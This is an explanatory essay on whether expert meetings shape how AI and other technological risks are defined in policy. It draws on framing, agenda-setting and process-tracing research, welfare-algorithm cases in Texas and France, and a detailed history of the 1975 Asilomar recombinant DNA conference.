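# Do expert meetings shape how AI risk is defined in policy?

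## What does it mean for a meeting to define a risk?

When a technology is new, few people outside its field can say what is dangerous about it, and governments have often turned to meetings of specialists to find out. In the 1970s biologists met to discuss gene splicing. Physicists from both sides of the Cold War met to discuss nuclear weapons, and climatologists met to discuss carbon dioxide. Since 2015 researchers, company executives and officials have held conferences, advisory groups and summits on artificial intelligence. Some of the definitions written at these meetings later appeared in binding rules. It is usually much harder to determine whether a definition is in a rule because of a meeting than to find it there.

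An expert meeting, or expert convening, is a meeting, series of meetings or appointed group in which invited specialists produce a shared statement on a problem. A conference where people only present papers does not count. To say that an expert meeting "defined" a risk is to claim both that the participants agreed on an account of the danger and that rule-makers later used this account because of the meeting. The shared statement usually settles the first claim but provides very little evidence for the second.

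### Framing

A framing is a choice about what the problem is, what causes it, who is responsible and which remedies to consider. The idea comes largely from communication research. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning more noticeable and easier to remember. People who frame an issue typically define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though a text may include only some of these.

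Suppose a city's housing office buys an AI system that reads benefit applications, and the system refuses one in twenty of the people who qualify. People can agree on these facts and still disagree about what sort of problem this is.

| Framing | Who takes charge | What they measure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | A consumer protection agency | How often the product fails, and whether the vendor knew | Fines, repayment, a corrected product |
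| Civil rights | An equality body or a court | Refusal rates for different groups | A ban or redesign, compensation |
| Labour | A labour ministry, with the unions | Decisions that no caseworker saw, posts lost | Human review, staffing guarantees |
| Security | A cybersecurity agency | Whether outsiders can alter files or trigger refusals | Attack tests, access controls |

The same system can pass one of these measurements and fail another. If the wrongful refusals fall evenly on every group, an equality body that compares refusal rates will find little to object to, but a consumer agency will still count every one of them. A system that made no errors would satisfy both and still worry the union. The security agency could pass a system that no outsider can tamper with, even if it still refuses one in twenty.

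Campaigners have already used several of these routes to challenge real welfare software. In January 2024 three American advocacy groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, about an automated system built by the contractor Deloitte. The system was built for Texas to decide who qualifies for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The National Health Law Program's *FTC Complaint Requests Investigation into Deloitte's Texas Medicaid Eligibility System* alleges that wrongful terminations and other errors harmed hundreds of thousands of enrollees, and asks the commission to pause the system and make details of its programming public. A later letter from the groups, Upturn's *Supplemental Evidence to our Federal Trade Commission Deloitte Complaint*, describes people on Medicaid as "consumers" and the errors as "unfair trade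 practices", terms that bring the case within the commission's remit. Deloitte rejected the complaint, according to Axios' *Software errors forced many to lose Medicaid, complaint to FTC alleges* (2024).

A similar grievance became a civil rights case in France. The family benefits agency, CNAF, uses an algorithm to give recipients a suspicion score and select people for checks. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) describes how low income, unemployment and disability benefits all raise the score. Twenty-five organisations have asked the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, to ban the algorithm on data protection and non-discrimination grounds. SAF's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), a document from the plaintiffs' side, reports that the national rights ombudsman confirmed the discrimination in observations to the court.

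New York State partly adopted a labour framing. Its LOADinG Act originally required human review and impact assessments for certain automated decisions by state agencies and protected employees, according to Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended*. The Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*, a critical account, notes that agencies could not use automated systems in ways that displaced workers or reduced their pay. When the teachers' union NYSUT (2025) supported an extension of the law, it presented human review as "protecting the important role public employees play". A civil rights lawyer might ask for the same review to protect applicants. Because a remedy can fit both framings, its presence in a statute does not by itself show which account of the problem legislators accepted.

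Wording alone can change what people choose. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600, one with a certain result and the other a gamble. The share who chose the certain programme was 72 per cent when it was described as saving 200 people and 22 per cent when it was described as letting 400 die.

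What a frame omits matters as much as what it includes. Entman observes that before the Gulf War of 1991, American news coverage offered a choice between war now and sanctions with war probably later, and rarely presented negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait as an option. Similarly, if nobody at an expert meeting would think of proposing a remedy, the participants never have to argue against it, and readers of their statement may not notice that it is missing. But Entman also warns that a frame's presence in a text does not guarantee that it will influence readers.

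### Five kinds of meeting

Expert meetings differ in who chooses the participants, who receives the statement, and how much of a record survives. All three affect what anyone can later prove.

Sometimes scientists organise a meeting themselves, as molecular biologists did at Asilomar in California in 1975. They choose the question and largely decide who attends. They can directly deliver self-regulation, meaning rules that a profession applies to itself, but anything more requires a government to act.

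Unofficial dialogue, also known as Track II diplomacy, brings together experts from rival states who do not represent their governments. The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, are the best-known example. Franz (1997) points out in *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change* that American and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear technology with each other long before agency officials or heads of state did. Such talks depend on discretion, which makes them hard for historians to study.

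International bodies sponsor assessments, which Franz defines as exercises in which people organise, evaluate and integrate scientific knowledge and present it in documents intended to prompt more research or policy action. For example, two United Nations agencies and an international council of scientific unions sponsored the 1985 climate conference at Villach, Austria. The sponsors fix an assessment's scope in advance and are its first audience.

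At a government summit, such as the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the host state chooses the guests and diplomats negotiate the declaration. Experts may supply the background papers and much of the vocabulary, but states sign the declaration, so a summit is only partly an expert meeting.

Lastly, public authorities appoint groups to advise them or to draft a text, like the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI of 2018. The experts' text reaches the official one in few steps, and these are often well documented. It is harder to tell whether the experts shaped the definition, because an authority that writes the mandate and picks the members may have settled the framing before the group first met.

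### Whose agenda?

People most often praise an expert meeting by saying that it "put the issue on the agenda", which is vague unless they say whose agenda. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon gave "agenda" its usual meaning, the set of problems to which officials, and the people outside government who are close to them, are paying serious attention at a given time. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) restates the old point that only some problems reach governments, because attention and resources are limited.

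Kingdon was writing about national politics. Franz needed something for an issue that crossed borders and began among researchers, and she looked for it in several places:

- Scientists have an issue on their agenda when they forge common research plans, hold conferences or carry out assessments on it.
- An international agency has it there when its governing board considers the issue, assigns money to it or starts a project. The UN Environment Programme was producing internal reports on ozone loss in 1975 and had a dedicated programme by 1977.
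- For governments, the sign is attention from ministers or heads of state, especially in international forums. A resolution of the UN General Assembly is one indicator, but if states then do nothing the issue is, in Franz's phrase, "a dead letter".
- The public agenda shows in the media, in legislatures and in the work of campaign groups.

Issues don't move between these agendas in a fixed order. Press coverage may push ministers to act or may follow what they are already doing, and national leaders sometimes fund the research that later appears to have alerted them. A meeting can therefore succeed completely in shaping the scientists' agenda without affecting any other. An issue can also reach every agenda under a framing that the experts never proposed. In the housing case, a statisticians' conference on error rates might get wide coverage and lead to a parliamentary debate about foreign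 software suppliers.

### Four traces in law

A framing that reaches the statute book leaves marks in the text. Four are worth looking for, and they are not equally informative.

A term is a word or phrase to which the law attaches duties. It is the easiest thing to borrow. Drafters pick up vocabulary from anywhere, and they can keep an expert group's phrase while changing its meaning. For example, a parliament could adopt the label "high-impact benefit system" but define it to exclude housing benefit.

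A threshold is a number that determines who must comply. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. A number shared by a meeting and a later policy is better evidence of the meeting's influence than shared wording, because there is rarely a natural reason to choose one figure over a nearby one. A shared round number is weaker evidence, because two committees could choose it independently.

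Developers and agencies use the list of covered risks to know which harms to look for. An unusual selection or grouping of harms is better evidence of where a list came from than the obvious entries are. The harms a list omits deserve as much attention as those it includes, for the reason Entman gives.

An institution, meaning an office with a mandate, a budget and staff, takes more to create than a phrase and tends to last longer. According to research reviewed in Haas (1992), *Introduction*, organisations seldom reconsider past choices without a crisis. His example is Norway's oil ministry, which in the 1970s applied its existing tanker safety regulations to offshore rigs. If a government makes its cybersecurity agency responsible for AI, the agency's staff will probably keep finding cybersecurity problems.

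Some influence leaves no trace of this kind. If experts persuaded a government not to adopt a rule, for example, the evidence would be in abandoned drafts.

### Why matching words are weak proof

Suppose that in March thirty welfare scholars publish a statement asking for an independent audit of any system that decides more than 40,000 claims a year, and that in November parliament passes a law with the same figure. The match shows only that the scholars got what they wanted, not that they influenced the law. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, uses "influence" to mean a causal relation between what an actor wants and what happens, and people sometimes get what they want without trying. *Structural lobbying power* (2026), which draws on a survey of interest-group leaders in eight European polities, is about how far organisations attain their goals with little or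 no lobbying. Dür thinks researchers who score influence by comparing wishes with outcomes are likely to overestimate it.

The alternative is process tracing, which means testing a causal claim by following dated documents, people and decisions from the supposed cause to the outcome. An analyst has to establish that the first event took place, that the later outcome occurred, and that the one caused the other, as Mahoney sets out the task. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, adds that one needs good snapshots of particular moments before one can say anything about change between them. For the audit law that means knowing what the draft said in February. Collier sorts evidence into four tests, here applied to the invented law:

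| Test | Example | If the claim passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Statement and law both say "independent audit" | Still relevant, unconfirmed | Slightly weaker |
| Hoop | The scholars' figure reached the drafters, by whatever route, before they wrote theirs | Still relevant, unconfirmed | Eliminated |
| Smoking gun | A drafting memo cites the statement for the 40,000 | Confirmed | Somewhat weaker |
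| Doubly decisive | A complete drafting file gives the source of every figure, and the statement is the only source for this one | Confirmed, and rivals eliminated | Eliminated |

Collier did not mean the boxes to be rigid, and his 2019 addendum to the article recommends Bayesian methods, which replace them with degrees. The weight of a piece of evidence is then a ratio: how probable it would be if the meeting had mattered, divided by how probable it would be if it had not. Say one starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the scholars' meeting produced the figure, a probability of 20 per cent. The shared phrase "independent audit" might have a probability of 0.9 if the meeting mattered and 0.6 if it did not, since everyone uses the phrase. The ratio is 1.5, and the probability rises to about 27 per cent. A memo citing the statement might be 0.3 against 0.01, a ratio of 30, and finding it as well would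 lift the probability to about 92 per cent. Searching for the memo and not finding it would lower the 27 only to about 21, because most meetings that matter leave no such memo. (The numbers are invented, and multiplying the ratios assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent.)

Real studies often have weaker evidence than a memo. Dür describes a well-known one by Maria Green Cowles, who credited a group of leading industrialists with a causal role in the passage of the Single European Act, the treaty behind the European single market. She relied on the group's access to decision-makers, the reappearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing. People who organise expert meetings can usually offer the same kinds of evidence. These look like what Collier calls straw-in-the-wind and hoop tests, and a false claim of influence could pass all of them.

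Two rival explanations need checking every time. One is a common earlier source. The scholars and the drafters may both have taken 40,000 from an audit office report of the previous year, in which case the figure would be in the law even without the meeting. Expert meetings are especially open to this objection because organisers invite people who have already published on the subject, and a consensus statement tends to contain what most of them already believed. Researchers can test for this by looking at what participants said before the meeting. Haas recommends reading members' early publications, testimony to legislatures, speeches and interviews to establish what they believed before tracing what they did with those beliefs.

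The other rival explanation is that officials already wanted a policy and would have found other experts to advise them. Perhaps the newspapers had reported evictions, the minister had promised a law, and her staff went looking for somebody to fill in the details. Haas's own account makes this quite likely, since he holds that failed policies, crises and unanticipated events send officials in search of advice. Franz has a similar worry about climate change. Some of what shaped the assessors' conclusions may also have moved the issue up the international agenda, which would make the assessments only "intervening variables", or intermediate steps in a causal chain.

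How much the meeting mattered depends on who else the minister's staff could have called. If every plausible adviser would have recommended audits above some size, the meeting did not cause the audit requirement, though it may have set the threshold at 40,000. If the other candidates were trade unionists who wanted a caseworker involved in every refusal, the choice of advisers made a large difference, and whoever chose them deserves part of the credit. Rival explanations need not exclude the original claim, a point that Collier's addendum takes from the political scientist Sherry Zaks. For example, a scandal can explain why a law was passed at all, while a meeting explains its content.

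To show that a meeting defined a risk in law, researchers need a record that the framing was new, or newly agreed, at the meeting, and a documented route from there to the people who drafted the rule. They also need some reason to think the rule would otherwise have read differently. Haas suggests comparing countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not, and comparing policy before and after. If the only evidence is that the rule resembles the meeting's framing and came soon after it, the claim is unproven but not necessarily false. Dür thinks process tracing tends to err in the opposite direction from word-matching, because researchers who cannot fill a gap in the chain of evidence may conclude that there was no influence. This mistake is most likely with unofficial dialogues, whose participants often agree not to quote one another.

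## When do researchers expect expert meetings to influence policy?

Tracing a rule back to a meeting takes a lot of archival work, so it would help to know beforehand which meetings are worth investigating. Political scientists and organisation researchers have several accounts of when experts influence governments, though most were not writing about meetings in particular. They disagree about how much a crisis matters, and about whether experts shape officials' goals or only advise on how to achieve them.

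### Experts as a network

Haas wanted to explain how governments come to coordinate their policies on technical problems such as ozone loss. His answer gives a large part to epistemic communities, networks of recognised experts whose members share four things:

- values that give them a reason to act, which he calls principled beliefs
- beliefs about what causes the problem, and therefore about which policies would change it
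- standards for judging evidence in their field
- a policy aim, which they presumably pursue because they think people will be better off for it

Haas's definition of an epistemic community is demanding because members must share values, causal beliefs, methods and a policy aim. Economists share methods and a body of knowledge but no single policy aim, so the profession as a whole does not qualify, though Haas thinks a subgroup such as the Keynesians might. Campaigners share values but do not necessarily agree on causes. Haas also expects that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if new data undermined their causal beliefs, while an interest group would carry on. The signatories of a conference statement usually do not qualify, since people can sign the same sentence about a danger while disagreeing about its cause.

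Researchers often use the term "epistemic community" more loosely than Haas did. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, counted 638 works that cite Haas's article and found that few identify a community by its four kinds of belief. Most use the phrase as a metaphor for any group of experts who give advice. The theory therefore has much less evidence behind it than its fame suggests.

The process Haas describes begins when officials are uncertain, meaning that they lack information about the situation or the general knowledge to judge where different actions would lead. Leaders in this position cannot easily tell who their allies will be or which strategy will keep them in power, and established procedures may stop working, so they ask for advice. They need experts to explain the physical or social process and the probable effects of interfering with it, not just supply raw data. Experts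 who do this may also tell a government what its interests are and rule out some options as unworkable, so that ministers still decide but have fewer options. Finally, some of the experts take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats, and policy can continue to follow their views after the original alarm has passed.

Officials may also seek expert advice to justify a policy they already want. Some contributors to the 1992 journal issue that Haas edited assumed that decision makers defer to anyone with credible technical advice, while others assumed that leaders defer only to advice that serves their existing goals. Officials who hire an adviser to justify a policy can also blame the adviser if it fails, although Haas thinks such advisers sometimes steer the policy in a direction the officials did not intend. He also notes that earlier studies of scientists'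 effects on American policy and regulation had found, at best, slight and short-lived influence.

This sequence doesn't require a meeting. Haas says that members need not meet regularly in any formal way, and he lists conferences alongside journals, joint research and informal contacts as channels for their ideas. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, gives meetings a bigger role. She argues that cohesive communities are more persuasive, and that cohesion depends partly on how often members meet face to face, especially informally and in small groups. For example, when senior EU military officials get rigid instructions from their capitals that clash with an existing consensus, they often stay away from the meeting and send deputies to read the instructions out. Cross presents her argument as a hypothesis for others to test. If she is right, a single conference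 of strangers should achieve little unless it is the first of a series.

Emanuel Adler, who wrote about nuclear arms control in the same 1992 issue, divided the process into stages. In innovation, experts work out a new understanding of a problem and a policy to go with it. Political selection is the point at which people in power adopt that policy rather than another. Diffusion carries it to other governments, and persistence means that it becomes routine and outlasts the people who introduced it. (In Adler's own case, selection in Washington came before diffusion to Moscow.)

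The stages are useful because a meeting can matter at one and be irrelevant at the next. In the invented case of the welfare scholars, their March statement belongs to the innovation stage, and the minister's decision to use their figure belongs to selection. Auditors might still be applying the 40,000 threshold twenty years later, when nobody remembers the reason for it. The scholars would then have had a lasting effect without doing anything more, but a researcher who interviewed the auditors would never hear of them. Adler takes this vocabulary from evolution, and Haas points out that anyone who says ideas are selected has to specify who or what selects them. In Adler's account politicians do, and their reasons may have little to do with the quality of the idea.

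### Waiting for an opening

Kingdon concluded from 247 interviews with people involved in American health and transport policy that three processes run largely independently in Washington. People notice problems through statistics, disasters or complaints about programmes. Specialists work on proposals, often for years and sometimes with no particular problem in view. Politics changes with elections, new administrations and what officials take to be the national mood. A proposal has its best chance when all three coincide, which Kingdon called a policy window. These windows close quickly, so someone has to be ready to connect the proposal to the problem. Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs, and they can be legislators, lobbyists or academics.

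He also found that presidents, prominent members of Congress, parties and the press do most to determine which problems get attention, while academics, civil servants and other specialists mainly affect the choice of solutions. If this holds beyond the United States, expert meetings should be more likely to supply the content of a rule than to bring its subject to ministers' attention.

Most proposals never reach a policy window because specialists drop those that would not work, would cost too much, or would conflict with the values of the people who have to adopt them. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff applied Kingdon's ideas to American AI policy. He found a striking level of attention to ethics, but he also discusses whether policymakers would accept ethics-related remedies and what constrains the agencies that would carry them out. His dissertation, *Setting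 the Agenda for AI* (2022), describes this attention as partly superficial and absorbed into concern about innovation and geopolitical competition. This happened even though experts dominated the agenda and the public had little visible effect on it.

Haas and Kingdon both give crises a large role, but their accounts predict different patterns in the policy records. If Haas is right, officials' stated aims should change after experts advise them. Kingdon's account suggests that the aims already existed or changed with an election, and that the experts' proposal predates the crisis.

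Cross thinks that Haas and the researchers who followed him tie experts' influence too closely to crises. She sees uncertainty as normal in international affairs and argues that the amount of it does not predict whether experts will succeed. A shock makes officials more likely to consult experts, but not necessarily to follow their advice, and a group that wants to be heard in an emergency may need to have built its reputation beforehand. One of her examples is cholera. Scientists agreed on its cause only in the late 1890s, and governments could then enact international sanitary guidelines for the first time. This agreement seems to have mattered more than any increase in alarm, though recurring epidemics had worried governments throughout.

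Researchers also disagree about whether experts have more influence when an issue is politically salient. Cross's review of the literature includes the political scientist Claudio Radaelli's view that experts are more persuasive when an issue is both uncertain and politically salient. Haas, however, reports studies in which informal cooperation between officials of different governments weakened as issues became salient and turned into high politics. Both could be true, since salience may bring experts into policy discussions along with rivals who outrank them.

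### Conferences that change a field, or keep it going

Organisation researchers have studied meetings more directly. They use "field" to mean the organisations and people who deal with one another over an issue, and "field-configuring event" to mean a gathering that changes how they do so. A gathering might do this by bringing together people who would not otherwise meet, or by letting them exchange sensitive knowledge behind closed doors.

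Hardy and Maguire (2010), in *Discourse, Field-Configuring Events, and Change in Organizations and Institutional Fields*, studied the United Nations conference that led to the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on toxic chemicals that persist in the environment. They examined how the accounts people give of a problem at such an event can change a whole field, concentrating on accounts of the insecticide DDT. The treaty restricts DDT but still allows countries to use it against insects that carry disease. That exception makes sense mainly if DDT is seen as a protection against malaria as well as a persistent poison, so it mattered which account negotiators accepted. But this conference had a mandate to produce a treaty, and it did produce one. A case like this can show how a meeting changes a field, but not how often meetings do so.

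The UN climate conferences are a better case for studying failure because there have been so many of them. In *On melting summits*, Schüssler, Rüling and Wittneben (2014) followed the series over time to explain why it had not led to effective solutions to global warming. They compared regular conferences with high-stakes ones, at which participants expected a major decision. They argue that the field grew more complex and the issues multiplied, so the conferences increasingly maintained the field instead of changing it. Each round gave more organisations a reason to attend the next. *Durban as a case in point* (2011), a blog post that draws on the same research, warned the UN climate secretariat not to neglect the content of policy while attending to the process.

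The Paris conference produced the Paris Agreement the year after the study came out. According to *Globalising the Climate*, observers of the talks classed Paris as a high-stakes conference because it was meant to close a negotiating cycle that had begun in 2007. A long series of conferences can evidently still end in a treaty. Whether Paris counts against Schüssler and colleagues depends on what one means by change, because they asked about effective remedies for warming, not signed texts.

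Summits on this scale are hard to study because no single observer can follow negotiations in dozens of rooms. Researchers have responded by attending in teams. Aykut, Braun and Rödder (2024) trace the history of this method in *Collaborative Ethnography of Global Environmental Governance*.

### Six emails to 7,300 legislators

Nearly all of this evidence comes from case studies, and nobody can rerun a treaty negotiation without the experts to see what changes. Researchers can make a similar comparison with emails, by varying what they send. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, describe a field experiment on American state legislators. In late 2021, they worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email about 7,300 legislators, nearly every state legislator in the country. Each received one of six messages at random, with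 an invitation to a webinar that December.

Some of the messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, some gave neutral expert information with fact sheets, and the control messages only described the think tank. Each version also emphasised either economic and geopolitical competition or social and ethical effects. The researchers measured engagement by recording who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended the webinar. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that, compared with the control messages, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent. The ethical framing did as well as the economic one among legislators of both parties.

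The percentages are relative to the response rate for the control message. If 5 in every 100 legislators had responded to that message, about 6.4 would have responded to the expert information and 6.7 to the story. An experiment with roughly 2,400 people in each group could not reliably tell those two rates apart. This supports the claim that stories did no detectably worse than expert information, but not that they worked better.

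The results give mixed support to Haas's idea that uncertainty creates demand for advice. Legislators in states without an AI law were more likely to respond, which fits the idea, but they responded to anecdotes as readily as to expertise, which fits it less well. However, every message came from the same think tank, so the experiment compares two styles an expert group could use, not experts with other sources. Legislatures with more staff and money also responded more, so the places with the least access to information were harder to reach.

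A click does not show how someone will vote, and attention can even work against a policy. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories can undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies. An experiment by the political scientist Adam Zelizer came closer to real decisions. He met about 75 legislators in a southern state and briefed each in person on four bills, chosen at random from 16 before the legislature, to see whether the information changed their positions. In an interview published as *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, introduces his work as part of "an optimistic account of lawmakers". Zelizer was working for a caucus of legislators, though, which gave him access that most conference organisers lack.

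### Are experts an outside cause?

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the relations between science, law and government, disagrees with the assumption in all these accounts that expertise reaches politics from elsewhere. In *States of Knowledge* (2004) and related work, she argues that societies settle what they know about the world at the same time as they settle how to govern it, a process she calls co-production. Regulators decide which questions count as scientific, pay for studies and choose whom to treat as an expert. Scientific categories in turn affect what agencies can see and do. If a ministry wrote the question for an expert meeting and picked the participants, the experts' influence on the ministry partly reflects the ministry's own choices.

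Some of the empirical work supports her view. Dunlop found that expert communities in the European Union and the United States interpreted the same evidence about growth hormones in cattle differently, and that governments used these interpretations to justify opposite policies. She also cites a survey of nuclear scientists whose policy preferences were associated with their country and their position on the left-right spectrum. If expert judgement varies with national politics, it is hard to treat as an independent cause of national policy.

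Haas had anticipated a version of the objection. He accepts that people construct the categories they use to describe the world and that social conditions affect technical advice. But he argues that experts are not all subject to the same conditions, and that people can detect and correct the resulting distortions over time. As evidence, he cites atmospheric scientists who stuck to their views on ozone against the immediate economic interests of the company that employed them. He also cites C. Everett Koop, the American surgeon general, who personally opposed abortion but resisted political pressure to oppose it on medical grounds.

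Cross replies that she sees no reason why a group should lose its independence because a government convened it or employs its members, and that such groups may have better access. She thinks it matters what the group does next, for example whether a committee goes beyond its formal functions or its members share professional norms that do not come from their posts.

These replies show that experts can act independently of their sponsors, but not that any particular group did. A government can also get the answer it wants by appointing honest experts who already believe it. Koop's refusal to do something that people with power over him wanted suggests that he was independent, and a committee that tells its sponsor something unwelcome provides similar evidence. When a group's report closely matches its mandate, Jasanoff's description is hard to rule out.

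### Conditions to check

A condition is useful only if someone can check it without knowing whether the experts influenced policy. Otherwise, it is easy to say that any government that took advice must have been uncertain. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) checked in advance by applying conditions from Cross's review to AI researchers in American and European laboratories. He judged most of the conditions favourable, but expected the "window of influence" to shrink as the subject became less new and more political. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, have since examined how partisanship took hold in American state AI policy, which had at first appeared bipartisan.

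Failures also need counting. Cross complains that most research on epistemic communities examines single cases, and one scholar she reviews, Anthony Zito, deliberately chose European acid rain policy as an easy test. Nobody knows how many meetings had everything in their favour and still changed nothing. With this caution, the research suggests seven conditions that make influence more likely:

- Officials are uncertain. The evidence would be requests for advice, or disagreement inside the government, dated before the meeting. A minister who has already announced her remedy does not meet this condition.
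- The experts agree about causes and remedies, and not only about the wording of a statement. A rival group with comparable credentials counts against it. In South Africa, according to a study that Dunlop cites, two expert communities offered opposed accounts of AIDS and radically different policies.
- They have access to a body that can act. A participant who later drafts the rule is stronger evidence than an official who sat in the audience.
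- That body can administer the remedy with powers, staff and procedures that it has or could soon get. Cross's review also mentions a good fit with existing institutional norms. This may favour modest remedies over better ones.
- A focusing event, meaning an accident, disaster or scandal that suddenly draws political attention, or some other political opening such as a change of government, arrives when the proposal is ready. If Cross is right about crises, this will explain the timing of a rule better than its content.
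- The remedy costs powerful interests little, or they are divided over it. The evidence here is unsettled. Haas takes John Ikenberry's study of the economic settlement after the Second World War to show that experts could agree only in areas away from the main political fights, while Cross describes the same study as a case of successful persuasion. She also cites trade experts who talked governments out of an entrenched preference for protecting their service industries.
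- Somebody follows up, by drafting text, taking a post in the responsible agency or convening further meetings with a definite task. Simply holding another conference is weak evidence of this, given what happened to the climate series.

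## How did the 1975 Asilomar conference make genetic engineering a question of laboratory safety?

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast to decide how to continue safely with a new genetic engineering technique. Sixteen months later the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, issued rules that built on their recommendations. The steps from the meeting to the rules are unusually well documented, but the meeting's own contribution is less clear because its organisers had largely decided what kind of problem they faced before anyone arrived.

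To make recombinant DNA, researchers use enzymes to cut DNA from different organisms and join the pieces. They then put the joined molecule into a host cell, usually a bacterium, which copies it as it multiplies.

### From a half-hour session to a moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Microbiologists who heard about the plan urged him to stop, and he did in early 1972 (Peterson 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). Many people entering the field had trained as biochemists and had never learned the routines that protect laboratory workers from infection.

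From the start, the scientists could have framed genetic engineering as more than a question of laboratory safety. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the German and American debates, describes how widely the press used the term in the early 1970s, often with dystopian overtones about altering human beings. Biologists discussed this too. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that Berg and about eighty others at a summer school in Sicily in 1971 argued until midnight about the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering.

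The discussion began to narrow to safety in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a closed research meeting. Herbert Boyer of the University of California described an enzyme that made splicing DNA much easier, and another participant remarked that they could now put together any DNA they liked. People wanted to discuss both the hazards and the social implications, but the two chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, found only half an hour for this the next morning, when many participants had already left. Those who remained agreed to write to the National Academy of Sciences to ask for an expert panel on the hazards. A slim majority also wanted to publish the letter, and it appeared in *Science* that September.

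The Academy turned to Berg, whose group of eight met for one day in April 1974. In a letter published that July, they asked scientists everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes for toxins, and on linking genes from animal viruses to bacterial DNA. They could not agree to stop a third kind of experiment, inserting random fragments of animal DNA, and wrote only that it should "not be undertaken lightly" (quoted in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). They also asked the NIH to appoint a committee to write guidelines and called for an international conference. Grace (2015) found in *The Asilomar Conference* that researchers everywhere seem to have observed the moratorium, including those who thought it mistaken.

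Britain acted before the conference met. In 1973 smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory and killed two people, so the public was already nervous. The Medical Research Council responded to Berg's letter by effectively banning the experiments it listed, and a working party under Lord Ashby reported on the hazards in January 1975, a month before Asilomar. This is good evidence that the safety framing did not originate at the conference, but the British were answering a letter from Berg and his colleagues, so it is not evidence that the framing would have arisen without them.

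### Who came and what they left out

Peterson counts 153 participants: 83 molecular biologists from the United States, 50 from other countries, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, gives 155, including 51 from abroad and 21 from the media.

The organisers invited people who were doing or considering recombinant DNA work, people the session chairs had chosen, and specialists who could help assess the hazards. Berg collected names from the organisers and the chairs of three working groups, drew up a list of about 150, and sent it back to them for comment. Because the organisers expected industrial production to create the largest hazards, they included researchers from General Electric, Merck, Roche and Searle. They also invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist who belonged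 to the radical group Science for the People. He could not come and suggested a younger member, but the organisers declined because they wanted senior scientists, not representatives of organisations.

Most participants therefore stood to lose time and money under strict rules. Several of the scientists later admitted that this affected their judgement. Grace reports that Berg, Singer and James Watson noticed colleagues who thought their own experiments were safe and other people's were dangerous. Robert Pollack, the biologist who had first challenged Berg, said that a "shade" comes over one's eyes when one's own work is at issue.

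Four subjects got little or no attention at the conference, though not all for the same reason. One was biological weapons, which David Baltimore, an organiser, said in his opening remarks were outside the scope of the meeting. One working group warned about military uses anyway and recommended an international ban.

In *CRISPR Democracy*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha report that the Asilomar programme included a session on ethics and law, but that the participants had not come to decide whether anyone should do this research at all. They add that the participants did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms because they felt they could not reliably assess it.

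The final statement's one sentence on commerce was a warning about serious longer-term problems from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture. Ownership of the technique did not come up, though Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had applied for a patent on it the year before, as Cernea Clark notes in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (2025).

### How the participants reached agreement

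Some scientists arrived at Asilomar not wanting to call any experiment hazardous, because they feared the moratorium would become permanent. Others thought governments would ban the research if scientists looked complacent. Berg later recalled that the debate shifted when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and applying stricter precautions to the riskier ones.

The working group on plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria carry and sometimes exchange, had come with a scale of this kind:

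| Class | What the group believed about the hazard |
|---|---|
| I | Known to be insignificant, and the organisms already exchange genes in nature |
| II | Can be reasonably assessed, probably minimal, and the organisms already exchange genes |
| III | Not fully predictable, but the new DNA should not make the host much more harmful, and infections would remain treatable |
| IV | Usually unknown, and the new DNA might significantly change the host's ability to cause disease or its place in nature |
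| V | Usually unknown, and the change could be severe |
| VI | Potentially so severe that nobody should do the experiment for now |

Such a scale allowed people to argue about where a particular experiment belonged without first agreeing on how dangerous the field was. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, reduced the six classes to four levels of risk, from minimal to high, plus a list of experiments to defer. They conceded that risk assessments might differ and asked only that containment match the estimated risk, with standards that started high and changed as knowledge improved.

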